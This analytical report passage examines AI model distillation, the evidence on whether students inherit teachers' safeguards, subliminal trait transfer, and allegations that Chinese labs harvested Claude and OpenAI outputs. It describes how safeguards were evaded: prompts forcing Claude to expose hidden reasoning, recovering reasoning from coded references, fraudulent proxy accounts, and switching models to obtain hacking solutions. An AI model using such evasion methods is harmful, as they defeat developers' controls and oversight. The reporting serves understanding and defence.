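In a more controlled comparison, Javaheri and colleagues trained small models on the same maths questions by distillation, by reinforcement learning, or by one followed by the other. The figures are average percentages of correct answers on three maths tests.

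| Student | Before training | Distillation only | Reinforcement learning only | Distillation, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B (Meta) | 2.2 | 19.8 | 24.3 | 30.5 |
| Gemma 2B (Google) | 10.6 | 13.5 | 14.7 | 21.5 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B (Alibaba) | 24.3 | 35.8 | 40.3 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 34.5 | 61.1 | 64.6 | 65.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.5 | 71.6 | 72.6 | 73.1 |

Reinforcement learning alone beat distillation alone for every model in the table, the opposite of DeepSeek's result. The teachers probably explain much of the difference. DeepSeek used R1, one of the best reasoning models of its time, while Javaheri and colleagues used Qwen models with at most 14 billion weights. They found one exception, a Qwen model specialised in maths that often wrote a program and then made up its output. Reinforcement learning strengthened this behaviour because the made-up output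 was often right, whereas distillation removed it because the teacher never did this.

The combination beat either method alone for all five models. Distilling first added six or seven points for Llama and Gemma, but at most 1.3 for the Qwen models. This suggests that a rival whose model is already good at a task gains less from distillation, at least with a teacher of this quality.

*Beyond Imitation* (2026) reports a similar pattern for students that learn from a teacher's probabilities. On olympiad-level problems, a student with 0.6 billion weights gained 4.3 points, one with 4 billion gained nothing, and one with 8 billion lost a point. The 4-billion-weight model had solved about 48% of the problems before training, so it had plenty of room to improve.

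Large gains can also exaggerate how much a student model learned from its teacher. *The Distillation Game* (2026) reports that Llama-3.2-3B went from 0.76% to between 52% and 55% on school-level word problems after training on reasoning from GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Training on questions and answers without the reasoning brought it to only 3.43%. But in Javaheri and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning without a teacher took the same model to 40.7% on the same test. Much of the improvement therefore probably came from the model using abilities it already had. On harder problems, the students trained on reasoning scored 12% to 16%, only slightly better than the 11% scored by the student trained without reasoning.

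Nearly all of these student models are tiny by frontier-laboratory standards, and most of the tests are in maths. Evidence about large models and long programming tasks comes mainly from the companies that want to prevent distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) states that the company's own research found significant gains in programming, reasoning and tool use from fewer exchanges than Chinese laboratories had collected in the campaigns it describes, but it gives no figures.

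According to a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic counts distillation as successful if a rival collects at least about 10,000 transcripts and its model really improves on demanding programming, hacking or biology tests. The DeepSeek experiment used 80 times as many examples.

### What the student does not get

Training makes the student behave more like the teacher but doesn't give it the teacher's weights. The student has its own weights, often in a different arrangement, and usually performs worse than the teacher. In *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026), two teachers with 8 billion weights scored about 68 on a text-labelling task, while their students, with 0.6 billion weights, scored 58 and 55.

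The answers also don't reveal how the developer trained the teacher. DeepSeek tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 and 16 billion weights and got no meaningful improvement on its main maths test, because the models began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. It succeeded only with models of 32 billion weights or more. A rival could collect millions of answers from DeepSeek's R1 without learning this. To get a better model next year, the rival has to work out its own training method or distil a newer teacher.

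Many of a model's safeguards are separate from the model itself. DeepSeek's service, for example, puts a filter around R1. When DeepSeek tested R1 with jailbreaks, 85.9% of its answers were unsafe without the filter and 4.3% with it. A student model trained on R1's answers doesn't come with that filter, and likewise a student trained on Claude's answers doesn't come with the classifiers that Anthropic uses with Claude.

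### Whether refusals carry over

A student can in principle learn its teacher's refusals along with the rest of its behaviour. Gudibande and colleagues found that their students became less toxic as they trained on more of ChatGPT's conversations, because they learned to decline some requests as ChatGPT did. But those conversations covered many subjects and included refusals. A rival that wants maths and programming data will choose prompts that the teacher has no reason to refuse, and will probably delete any refusals it gets because they don't help the student learn either subject.

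Training on such harmless data can even weaken refusals the student had already learned. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that students from several model families became more useful but also complied with more harmful requests. The student in *DART* (2026) learned its teacher's reasoning about when to treat groups of people differently, but not the restraint that kept the teacher's answers safe.

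Deliberately distilling refusals can also fail. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) describes an attempt to make models resist jailbreaks in several languages by training them on a safer model's responses. Only 3.1% of the jailbreaks worked on the teacher, OpenAI's o1-mini, but the students became less safe, possibly because training magnified the teacher's few failures.

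The damage varies by type of behavior. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compares models distilled from a reasoning teacher with ordinary chat models. On harmless prompts, the distilled models gave toxic answers slightly more often (20.3% against 17.7%) and stereotyped answers about twice as often (10.5% against 4.9%). But they were better at protecting private information, leaking it 50% of the time in one extraction test, compared with 97% for the chat models.

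Anthropic says that a student model will lack Claude's safeguards, a claim it also makes in defence of its contract terms. It also says that distilling a frontier model can help a student model acquire dangerous abilities in biology or hacking, even if the collected exchanges contain little about those subjects. This is plausible, because better general reasoning helps with almost any task, but Anthropic has published no measurements of the effect's size.

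The evidence supports a weaker claim than Anthropic's. A student doesn't reliably inherit its teacher's refusals and may lose some of its own, but how safe it ends up depends largely on how much its developer cares about safety. The developer can add safety training afterwards, as DeepSeek did for R1 with a reward model trained on 106,000 examples labelled safe or unsafe. Some newer methods also correct the student's own attempts during training, which reduces the trade-off between safety and ability, according to *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026).

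### Hidden traits

A student can also pick up traits from answers that seem unrelated to them. In experiments on "subliminal learning", researchers tell a teacher to love a certain animal and then have it continue lists of random numbers. They delete everything except the numbers and train a student on them. The student may then name the teacher's favourite animal when asked for its own.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect is real but fragile. They used LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small addition to the model instead of all its weights. In one experiment, training on 10,000 lists of numbers raised the share of answers that mentioned wolves from 8.9% to 50.4%. Without the system prompt used in training (the standing instructions to the model), the share was only 12.9%. The effect also depended on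 the size of the LoRA addition, and it disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights.

A teacher model can also pass on such traits through ordinary prose. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) used a teacher with a strong preference for one animal to paraphrase unrelated text. Students trained on the paraphrases named that animal up to 19 percentage points more often, even when the text expressed dislike of it. A developer could therefore read every training example without finding anything wrong.

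The danger is probably small for a rival that distils a competitor's model. In these experiments, the teacher and student usually start as the same model, whereas a rival's model and Claude have different origins. A large laboratory is also more likely to train all the weights. Still, a developer that distils its own models could unknowingly pass a fault from one generation to the next, as could companies that build on the same open model.

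### Catching up with the teacher and passing it

A developer that trains on another model's answers can skip much of the trial and error. The teacher model's developer had to discover which ways of reasoning work, often through expensive reinforcement learning, while the follower gets thousands of examples of the result. In DeepSeek's comparison, fine-tuning on such examples improved a 32-billion-parameter model much more than a long run of reinforcement learning did.

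Imitation alone doesn't train the student to outperform the teacher, since the loss is lowest when the two behave identically. Filtering the teacher's answers relaxes this limit a little. If the teacher solves a certain kind of problem 60% of the time and the rival keeps only the correct solutions, the student trains on better work than the teacher's average and may become more reliable than the teacher. A rival can also combine the best answers from several teachers. But a problem that none of the teachers ever solves adds no correct solutions to the training data.

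The student is also copying a model that is already for sale. Suppose the leader uses a new model for two months before releasing it, and a rival then needs three months to collect answers and train on them. Even a perfect copy would only match what the leader had five months earlier. Distillation alone could cut an eight-month gap to five months but no further, and the rival would have to repeat the work with every release to keep it there.

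Reinforcement learning lets a student improve beyond its teacher's level, because the reward depends on whether an answer is correct, not on whether it resembles the teacher's. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, a version of R1 that learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone, without a teacher's examples, went from 15.6% to 77.9% on the AIME problems. A student that first learns to imitate its teacher well and then trains in this way may eventually pass it.

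None of these experiments shows that happening. The smallest Qwen model in Javaheri and colleagues' study reached 41.6% after both kinds of training, while its teacher scored 64.6%. A rival would probably need a base model about as good as the teacher's, a large supply of hard problems with checkable answers, and enough chips for reinforcement learning, which uses more computing power than any other stage after the initial training. A laboratory with all of these could probably build a comparable model without distillation, though it would take longer.

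## The accusations against DeepSeek

DeepSeek, a developer in Hangzhou, China, released R1 on 20 January 2025. The model performed nearly as well as OpenAI's o1, the best-known reasoning model then on sale. Within days, American officials and companies suggested that DeepSeek had built R1 by distilling OpenAI's models. OpenAI and Anthropic have since made more detailed accusations, but most of the new detail concerns what DeepSeek did after R1.

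### The first accusations

The earliest evidence dates from the autumn of 2024. Bloomberg reported in January 2025 that Microsoft's security researchers had seen people they believed were linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. Microsoft, then OpenAI's largest investor, alerted OpenAI. According to the Financial Times, the two companies investigated accounts they thought were DeepSeek's and blocked them on suspicion of distillation.

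The timing is consistent with the accusation, because DeepSeek released V3, the model R1 is built on, in December 2024 and could have used the data for either model. But both newspapers relied on unnamed sources, and neither Microsoft nor OpenAI has published the number of requests or their content. The reports are reasonable evidence that someone was collecting OpenAI's answers in bulk, but weaker evidence that it was DeepSeek.

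On 28 January 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, told Fox News there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, but he didn't present any. OpenAI was more cautious, telling the Financial Times that it had seen "some evidence" of distillation and declining to give details. At about the same time Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, congratulated DeepSeek and wrote that its paper showed it had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. Chen had no obvious reason to flatter a competitor. However, a company can discover a training method independently and still train on answers from another company's model.

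OpenAI became more specific that April, when the House Select Committee on China published a report on DeepSeek. OpenAI told the committee that DeepSeek's employees had bypassed its safeguards to extract reasoning, and had used its models to grade answers and to filter and transform training data. All of this would be useful to a developer building a reasoning model. The committee thought it highly likely that DeepSeek had used distillation. But in its statement, OpenAI did not say when the employees did this or which DeepSeek model benefited, and the underlying records remained private.

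### What DeepSeek says about R1

DeepSeek replied most fully in the version of the R1 paper that *Nature* published in September 2025 after peer review. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that the company told the referees R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models.

DeepSeek trained R1 from V3-Base, a version of V3. The training data for V3-Base came "solely from ordinary web" pages and e-books, according to the paper's supplement, as quoted by GMT8 Press. DeepSeek acknowledged that some of those pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3-Base may have learned from them indirectly. The company said it had not added such text on purpose.

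Any developer that trains on recent web pages also trains on some of ChatGPT's answers, which makes some popular evidence against DeepSeek much weaker. When V3 came out, for example, it sometimes told users that it was ChatGPT. Copyleaks, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, later reported that its classifiers attributed about 74% of R1's writing to OpenAI. Deliberate distillation could explain both findings, but so could ordinary training on web pages.

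DeepSeek's denial leaves open questions about the training that turned the base model into the finished one. The first version of the paper says DeepSeek obtained some of the few thousand worked examples for R1 by prompting "models" to write detailed answers, but doesn't say whose. Others came from R1-Zero, and human editors tidied the results. A few thousand answers would have been cheap to buy from OpenAI. If DeepSeek's statement to the referees is true, it didn't do this, but readers can't check that from the paper.

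The two companies' accounts of the grading are also hard to reconcile. DeepSeek's paper names V3 as the judge that compared answers for R1's reward model, while OpenAI told Congress that DeepSeek's staff had used OpenAI's models to grade answers. Both could be true if the staff were working on another model, or on a part of R1's training that the paper doesn't describe.

DeepSeek has not published the training data. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* complains that the main text of the *Nature* paper describes the data in a single sentence. But Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who refereed the paper, said DeepSeek "basically showed its hand" by submitting to peer review, according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*. That is a fair description of the method and the weights, which other researchers can test, but the referees had to rely on DeepSeek's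 own account of where the data came from.

### What outsiders credit to DeepSeek

DeepSeek published group relative policy optimisation, the reinforcement learning method behind R1, in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI released the first version of o1. The usual method at the time trained a second model to estimate how well each attempt was going. DeepSeek's method instead compares each attempt with the average score of a group of attempts at the same problem, which saves a lot of memory and computing power. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that almost all work on reinforcement learning for language models in 2025 might have drawn on R1 in some way.

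DeepSeek had also redesigned the model itself. Its V2 model, released in May 2024, compressed the stored record of the text it had already read, which made long conversations much cheaper to run. A rival can't learn such a design by asking a competitor's model questions, because the answers don't show how the model stores text.

People also suspected distillation because R1 seemed too cheap. GMT8 Press reports that the supplement gives R1's training cost as only $294,000. That figure covers only the step from V3-Base to R1. DeepSeek estimated that V3 had cost nearly $6 million, and neither figure includes salaries or failed experiments. Starting from a strong base model would make the last step cheap whether or not DeepSeek had bought answers from another developer's model, so the low cost is weak evidence of distillation.

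### OpenAI's memo to Congress

On 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent the House Select Committee a memo accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of OpenAI and other American laboratories, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI said it had detected "new, obfuscated methods" of evading its defences. It said accounts associated with DeepSeek's employees had reached its models through third-party services that hid the source of the requests, and that the employees had written code to collect the models' answers automatically.

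This accusation was stronger than OpenAI's in January 2025 because it connected the activity to DeepSeek's own staff and described what they did. If it is accurate, DeepSeek also knew that OpenAI did not want it as a customer, since a company with permission has no need to disguise its requests. Lawmakers could still learn little from the memo about the effect on DeepSeek's models, because evidence that engineers collected answers doesn't show how many were used in training or whether the model improved.

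*OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, took the allegations as a sign that China relies on distillation to get around American limits on chip exports. OpenAI would not find it easy to prove in court that DeepSeek "stole" its intellectual property, because a model's answers probably have no copyright. The allegation is better described as a breach of OpenAI's terms.

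OpenAI was also trying to influence policy with its letter, titled "Updated Stakes for American-Led, Democratic AI". A company that asks Congress for help against a competitor will naturally choose its most damaging evidence, which is a reason to want the records but not to assume that OpenAI invented them. According to the Taipei Times, OpenAI had been raising the matter privately since shortly after R1's release.

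### Anthropic's first report

Eleven days after OpenAI's memo, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers of using fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers. Anthropic attributed more than 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, less than 1% of the three companies' total.

Some of the requests were for reasoning on a wide range of tasks. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the steps that could have led to a finished answer, which would produce reasoning traces for a student model to imitate. In other requests, Claude graded answers against a list of criteria so that DeepSeek could use Claude as a reward model in reinforcement learning.

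DeepSeek also had Claude rewrite politically sensitive questions about dissidents, party leaders or authoritarianism so that a censor would accept them. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek probably wanted to train its own models to steer conversations away from such subjects. This would help DeepSeek comply with Chinese content rules but would hardly make its models more capable.

Anthropic says it noticed groups of accounts that shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic in identical patterns. It then traced the accounts to "specific researchers at the lab" by examining the requests' metadata, which can include an internet address, the time, and details of the software in use. Anthropic did not say which details identified the researchers, perhaps because publishing them would show others what to hide. It said it had "high confidence" in its attribution of all three campaigns and that other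 companies had corroborated it in some cases.

If the metadata identified individual employees, it is better evidence than Microsoft's reported suspicion of a link, but it does not establish that DeepSeek's managers ordered the work. An individual researcher might have used Claude without permission, though coordinated accounts with shared payments look more like a company project.

The 150,000 exchanges in Anthropic's report are few for a laboratory of DeepSeek's size. They would not have covered even the judgements V3 had to make for R1's reward model, which numbered at least 264,000. But the first stage of R1's training used only a few thousand examples, and Anthropic puts the minimum for successful distillation at about 10,000. DeepSeek could therefore have gained something useful from the exchanges, especially where its own model was weak.

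Anthropic also argued that the three laboratories' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, and that distillation strengthens the case for export controls, which the company already supported. The DeepSeek figures don't justify a claim that broad. DeepSeek did not respond to the accusation at the time, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

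### Customers' requests passed to Claude

In its September 2026 report, Anthropic attributed more than 12.1 million exchanges to DeepSeek over 14 days in July, about 860,000 a day. That was 80 times as many as it had attributed to DeepSeek in the whole campaign it described in February.

Many programmers use coding tools such as Claude Code or OpenCode with a model from another company, including DeepSeek's. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek looked for signs of these tools in its customers' requests and tagged the customers who used them. Anthropic says DeepSeek passed some of those customers' requests to Claude Opus while the customers thought a DeepSeek model was doing the work.

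DeepSeek would have gained realistic programming tasks, each paired with Claude's attempted solution, without having to invent the tasks itself. Its staff could also have seen how the customer responded. Requests from real Claude Code users would have looked much like Anthropic's ordinary traffic, which may have made them harder to detect.

Anthropic says DeepSeek saved exchanges with Claude for training and found a way around the controls that hide Claude's full reasoning. In DeepSeek's own experiments with R1, training on full reasoning traces greatly improved small models.

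It is unclear how many training examples DeepSeek obtained from the 12.1 million exchanges, because a coding tool may send dozens of requests to complete one task. If the average were 50, the total would represent about 240,000 tasks. Some exchanges may also have only answered customers or processed data that DeepSeek already had. Even so, the total probably included enough material to matter, which was doubtful for the February total.

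The relayed requests are better evidence than traffic patterns alone. Anthropic describes an employee of a Chinese technology company who analysed the plans for a flagship AI programme, engineers building a case management system for a Chinese police force, and an IT worker whose requests exposed working passwords for a Russian government database. People like these had no reason to send such material to Anthropic, and if they believed they were using DeepSeek, then DeepSeek or an intermediary must have forwarded it.

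Ruling out an intermediary takes more information. Anthropic found that the same proxy networks carried traffic for several Chinese developers, so an account's history may not identify the company behind a particular request. Anthropic also did not explain how it learned that DeepSeek was tagging customers, a step that would have taken place on DeepSeek's own computers. The tags may have remained in the forwarded requests, or DeepSeek's engineers may have asked Claude for help with the code.

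People outside both companies can check this accusation, unlike the earlier ones. A customer with records from July could compare them with the exchanges that Anthropic logged. The Chinese authorities could inspect DeepSeek's servers, and The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reports that the country's internet regulator is investigating. Stan's *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (2026) reports that by 22 September the regulator had not decided on any penalty and DeepSeek had made no public comment. Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry has rejected the US government's broader distillation accusations as having no basis in fact or law, but that doesn't address the specific claim about DeepSeek's customers.

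If the claim is true, anyone who tested a DeepSeek model through one of these coding tools in July may have been testing Claude part of the time.

### Was R1 distilled?

Some people now treat it as an established fact that DeepSeek used distillation to create R1. Mahmood, of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, told the House Select Committee in written testimony in April 2026 that DeepSeek had created R1 through a distillation attack. He added that DeepSeek's paper described using external data to improve the model. Every developer uses external data, so this doesn't show that the data came from OpenAI.

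R1's main reasoning ability probably came from reinforcement learning. R1-Zero learned to reason without examples from a teacher model, and other labs have since reproduced the basic effect on a smaller scale. Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, who reviewed the *Nature* paper, said he couldn't be completely sure that DeepSeek hadn't trained R1 on OpenAI's examples, but he thought the replications showed that DeepSeek's method was probably good enough without them.

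V3-Base might have already absorbed OpenAI's reasoning from the web, with reinforcement learning merely bringing it out. To test this, DeepSeek trained Qwen2-Math-7B, a small Alibaba model released before o1. It also improved substantially and overtook GPT-4o on competition maths, so text from o1 can't have been essential. Answers from older OpenAI models might still have helped, since Alibaba's training data presumably contained some too.

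OpenAI's models may still have made a smaller contribution to R1. Some text from OpenAI's models almost certainly reached R1 through web pages, as DeepSeek admits. DeepSeek quite possibly also bought answers from OpenAI for the early worked examples, for writing tasks or for filtering data, which would fit both Microsoft's reported observations and OpenAI's statement to the committee. Such help might have saved DeepSeek weeks of work without being the source of R1's reasoning ability.

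Anthropic's reports add almost nothing on this question. Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, a month after R1, and the July 2026 campaign can't have contributed to a model from the previous year. The reports make it likely that DeepSeek has collected Claude's answers for its later models, but how much those models gained is unknown. Anthropic names the versions of Alibaba's Qwen that it believes were trained on Claude's reasoning, but doesn't name any DeepSeek models.

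OpenAI's and Microsoft's logs could show what the suspected accounts asked for in 2024, how many answers they received and when. That would establish what DeepSeek had available before R1, but not what it used. DeepSeek's training files could partly show what it used. An independent auditor with both sets of records could search R1's few thousand worked examples for passages that match OpenAI's logged answers. Long exact matches would be strong evidence that DeepSeek used those answers. Finding no matches would be weaker evidence that it didn't, because DeepSeek could have rewritten them. The search would also miss any use of OpenAI's models as graders, which need not leave any of OpenAI's text in the examples.

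## Alibaba, Zhipu and other Chinese developers in 2026

DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges in July 2026 were a small part of the traffic that Anthropic traced to Chinese developers that summer. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group that develops the Qwen models, accounted for more than 151 million exchanges between May and July. It trained Qwen on Claude's answers and also used Claude to help with research for its next models. Alibaba is the clearest example so far of a company doing both.

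### How Alibaba used Claude

Anthropic normally hides Claude's full reasoning from customers. According to Anthropic's September report, Alibaba got round this by adding a fixed prompt to every request. The prompt made Claude write out its reasoning between text tags in the visible answer, before the final result. Alibaba saved these answers from Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, turned them into supervised fine-tuning examples and used them to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7.

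The requests focused on software engineering, agents, multi-step tasks, and kernels. A kernel here is probably a small program that carries out a model's calculations on a chip. Faster kernels allow more training on the same hardware, which is especially valuable to a Chinese developer because US export controls limit the chips it can buy. If Qwen learned to write good kernels from Claude, Alibaba could keep using that skill after losing access to Claude.

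Alibaba's staff also used Claude directly in their research, to develop new model architectures, reinforcement learning environments and internal infrastructure for building models. An environment is a practice task with automatic scoring. For example, a developer might take a working program, introduce a bug and write tests that pass only when the model has fixed it. An employee of a frontier company told the Georgetown workshop about doing this work with internal tools, whereas Alibaba got similar help from another company's model.

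This help matters because a developer that only imitates Claude has to wait for each new Claude model before it can improve further. With good environments and infrastructure, Alibaba can do more of its own reinforcement learning and keep improving between Claude releases. It also keeps the environments when Anthropic closes Alibaba's accounts.

Claude's help with architecture probably mattered least. In experiments by Epoch AI and by Kirgis and colleagues, models did well at engineering but poorly at judging which ideas to pursue. Alibaba's experienced researchers, however, could choose the ideas themselves and have Claude write the code to test them. Anthropic did not say how many requests concerned research, or whether any results went into a released Qwen model. A few thousand requests about a faulty training system could help Alibaba more than a million saved answers, but would be a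 tiny fraction of the 151 million total.

Alibaba's campaign centred on Opus 4.6 and 4.7, which came out before Fable 5 and its limits on help with frontier model development.

### From 29 million exchanges to 151 million

Anthropic first accused Alibaba of illicitly extracting Claude's capabilities in a letter of 10 June to the two senior members of the Senate Banking Committee. The letter alleged 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the exchanges targeted software engineering and the reasoning of agents.

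The September figure is five times as large, and Anthropic has not explained the difference. Much of it could be later traffic. The June count averages 640,000 exchanges a day over 45 days. If the pace was steady, about 23 million of those exchanges came after 1 May and are in both counts. That leaves 128 million for the 56 days from 6 June to the end of July, or about 2.3 million a day. Anthropic reported a peak of nearly 3 million a day, so the two counts are consistent with a campaign that more than tripled its pace after the letter.

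Anthropic may also have linked more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba by September. But if the growth was real, most of the campaign took place after Anthropic had identified it. In September Anthropic described one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, which it banned, and a second pool of unstated size, to which Alibaba quickly moved its traffic. Neither description obviously matches the 25,000 accounts in the letter.

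In the letter, Anthropic also argued that distillation helps China reach the capabilities of Mythos Preview, a restricted model stronger than Opus. However, Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil either Mythos Preview or Mythos 5. A student model that only imitates Opus won't reach Mythos's level, so Alibaba would have to close the remaining gap with its own training. For that, the environments may matter more than the answers.

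### What the answers would have cost

Anthropic has not published the number of tokens in these exchanges, so any cost estimate is rough. If Opus costs $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, and an average exchange has 2,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, the input costs 1 cent and the output 2.5 cents. At 3.5 cents each, the 151 million exchanges would cost about $5.3 million.

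Coding agents usually send much more text because each request includes the files and the earlier steps. If each exchange had 30,000 tokens of input, it would cost 17.5 cents and the total would be about $26 million, before any discount for repeated input.

Alibaba probably paid less than either estimate. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), proxy resellers offer access at a fraction of the official price, and some open accounts with stolen cards. Even the higher estimate is small compared with the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that Toner says it costs to create a leading model. Alibaba's obstacle was Anthropic's refusal to sell to Chinese-owned companies, which it evaded, rather than the price.

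### Cleaning and grading data at Zhipu and Xiaomi

Zhipu, a Beijing developer known abroad as Z.ai, used Claude largely to improve data it already had. Anthropic attributed more than 3.4 million exchanges to it over 17 days in June and July. In one ten-day period, Zhipu rotated through 273 fraudulent accounts to extract reasoning traces from Claude Opus 4.8. It then used Claude to clean the traces for training its GLM models, and this cleaning made up most of the period's 3 million exchanges.

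Zhipu also used Claude to judge answers from Zhipu's own models, score and filter training data, and write practice tasks with solutions and tests. If Claude removes the worst third of a set of examples, for instance, GLM learns from better ones without copying any of Claude's text.

Before releasing GLM 5.3, Zhipu worked on the model's hacking skills. Its researchers used public records of software vulnerabilities to build capture-the-flag challenges, in which a hacker must break into a system and find a hidden piece of text. They first tried Anthropic's Fable model, but its safeguards against hacking degraded the results so much that they gave up on it. They then collected solutions from another US developer's best model and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade them. According to Anthropic, Zhipu's employees chose these two models because they thought the safeguards were weaker.

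This case is more worrying than the general risk that a student model might acquire dangerous abilities along with better reasoning, because Zhipu set out to distil a dangerous ability. Fable's safeguards seem to have worked, but their main effect was that Zhipu got the solutions from a competitor instead.

The phone maker Xiaomi saved conversations and coding sessions from people using its MiMo models and replayed them to Claude, in more than 400,000 exchanges over 20 days in March and April. If a programmer had asked MiMo to fix a program, for example, Xiaomi could give Claude the same request and train MiMo on Claude's attempt. Claude also reconstructed the software environments from those sessions, wrote both sides of imaginary conversations between developers and a model, and graded answers. Unlike DeepSeek, Xiaomi does not appear to have shown Claude's answers to its customers.

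Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered a free trial of MiMo-V2-Pro to collect these sessions from developers around the world. Most of the replaying began as the trial was ending, which fits the theory. But companies often give away new products for ordinary commercial reasons, and Xiaomi could have decided only later to use the sessions.

### Other people's conversations with Claude

MiniMax, a Shanghai developer, ran the largest campaign in Anthropic's February report, with more than 13 million exchanges about coding and software tool use. Anthropic matched the campaign's timing to MiniMax's public product plans and was still watching when MiniMax released the model it had been training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

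A follower can therefore start copying a new teacher model almost immediately. It still has to collect enough answers, train on them and test the result, and those steps probably account for most of the delay. Anthropic would delay MiniMax by two months if it kept a new model from the public for that long, but by a day at most if it released the model quietly.

Anthropic says that by September MiniMax had set up a proxy reseller through a shell company with no obvious link to MiniMax. The reseller offers models from Anthropic and OpenAI but no Chinese models, not even MiniMax's own. Anthropic infers that MiniMax built the service to collect customers' exchanges with the models for training. That is plausible, but the choice of models could also have a simpler explanation. People in China can't buy Claude directly, so a reseller can make money from it, but they don't need a reseller to get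 a Chinese model.

Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, passed its customers' requests to Claude much as DeepSeek did. In one ten-day period it relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Each account averaged five or six requests per day, about as many as an ordinary user might make, whereas Alibaba's accounts averaged roughly 850 each on its busiest day. In one of the relayed requests, a user probably affiliated with the Chinese military asked Kimi to analyse surveillance footage of a particular person in Chengdu.

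Moonshot also recovered the reasoning that Anthropic hides. Anthropic returns a coded reference in place of the full text, which lets its servers look up the reasoning later in the same conversation. Moonshot saved the reference, opened a new session and got Claude to turn the reference back into the original text. Anthropic attributed more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot between May and July, up from 3.4 million in the February report. In the earlier campaign, details attached to the requests had matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

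SenseTime, a company known for face recognition, bought conversations with Claude from data vendors. The vendors got them from apps and routing services that recorded what their users sent and received. Anthropic can't stop such a purchase by closing SenseTime's accounts, because the original requests came from other customers, many of whom may be legitimate.

SenseTime also used Claude as a research engineer to train a SenseTime model on Claude's answers. Claude wrote the distillation software, launched the training runs and monitored them.

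### What the exchange counts leave out

Anthropic's totals cover periods of very different lengths, so the table also gives daily averages.

| Developer | Period | Exchanges | Average per day | Main uses of Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May–July 2026 | Over 151 million | 1.6 million | Reasoning traces; practice environments, infrastructure and architecture research |
| Moonshot | May–July 2026 | Over 23 million | 250,000 | Reasoning traces; answers for Kimi's customers |
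| MiniMax | Reported in February 2026 | Over 13 million | Not published | Coding and tool use |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 | Reasoning traces; cleaning and grading data; hacking challenges |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 | 20,000 | New answers to saved sessions; environments; grading |
| SenseTime | Not published | Not published | Not published | Writing the distillation software; running and monitoring training |

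These figures are a poor measure of how much each company gained, because one exchange may be a complete worked solution, a single step in a long coding task or a score out of ten. If Alibaba's coding tasks took 50 exchanges each, its total would represent about 3 million tasks. That is still nearly four times the 800,000 examples DeepSeek used to distill R1 into smaller models, but Alibaba may have discarded many of its tasks.

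The counts also exclude traffic that Anthropic failed to detect, answers from other companies' models and conversations bought from vendors. Attributing the traffic is difficult too, because some of the accounts in Alibaba's second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

Zhipu's success shows that the volume of traffic a developer collects is only loosely related to its models' capability. In June, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was level with GPT-5.5 on the leaderboard of the testing company Artificial Analysis while costing roughly 80% less, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Anthropic counted 44 times as much traffic from Alibaba as from Zhipu, but this doesn't mean that Qwen gained 44 times as much. The comparison also doesn't show that distillation was unimportant to Zhipu. GLM-5.2 was out by 24 June, so much of the traffic that Anthropic counted may have come too late to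 affect it, and Zhipu may have collected other answers earlier.

Even a complete record of the training data would not show how much a company gained from Claude, because the company might have reached a similar result without it. To measure the gain, Alibaba could train two copies of the same Qwen model with equal computing power, one on Claude's answers and the other on data from Alibaba's own models and staff, and compare their scores. Small-scale experiments by Javaheri and colleagues suggest that the gain would be smaller on tasks Qwen could already do well.

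Measuring the effect of the research help would require a separate experiment in which some of Alibaba's teams worked with Claude and others worked without it. Comparing finished models can't show whether an improvement came from good answers in the training data or from a training system that Claude helped repair.

### The American agencies' advisory

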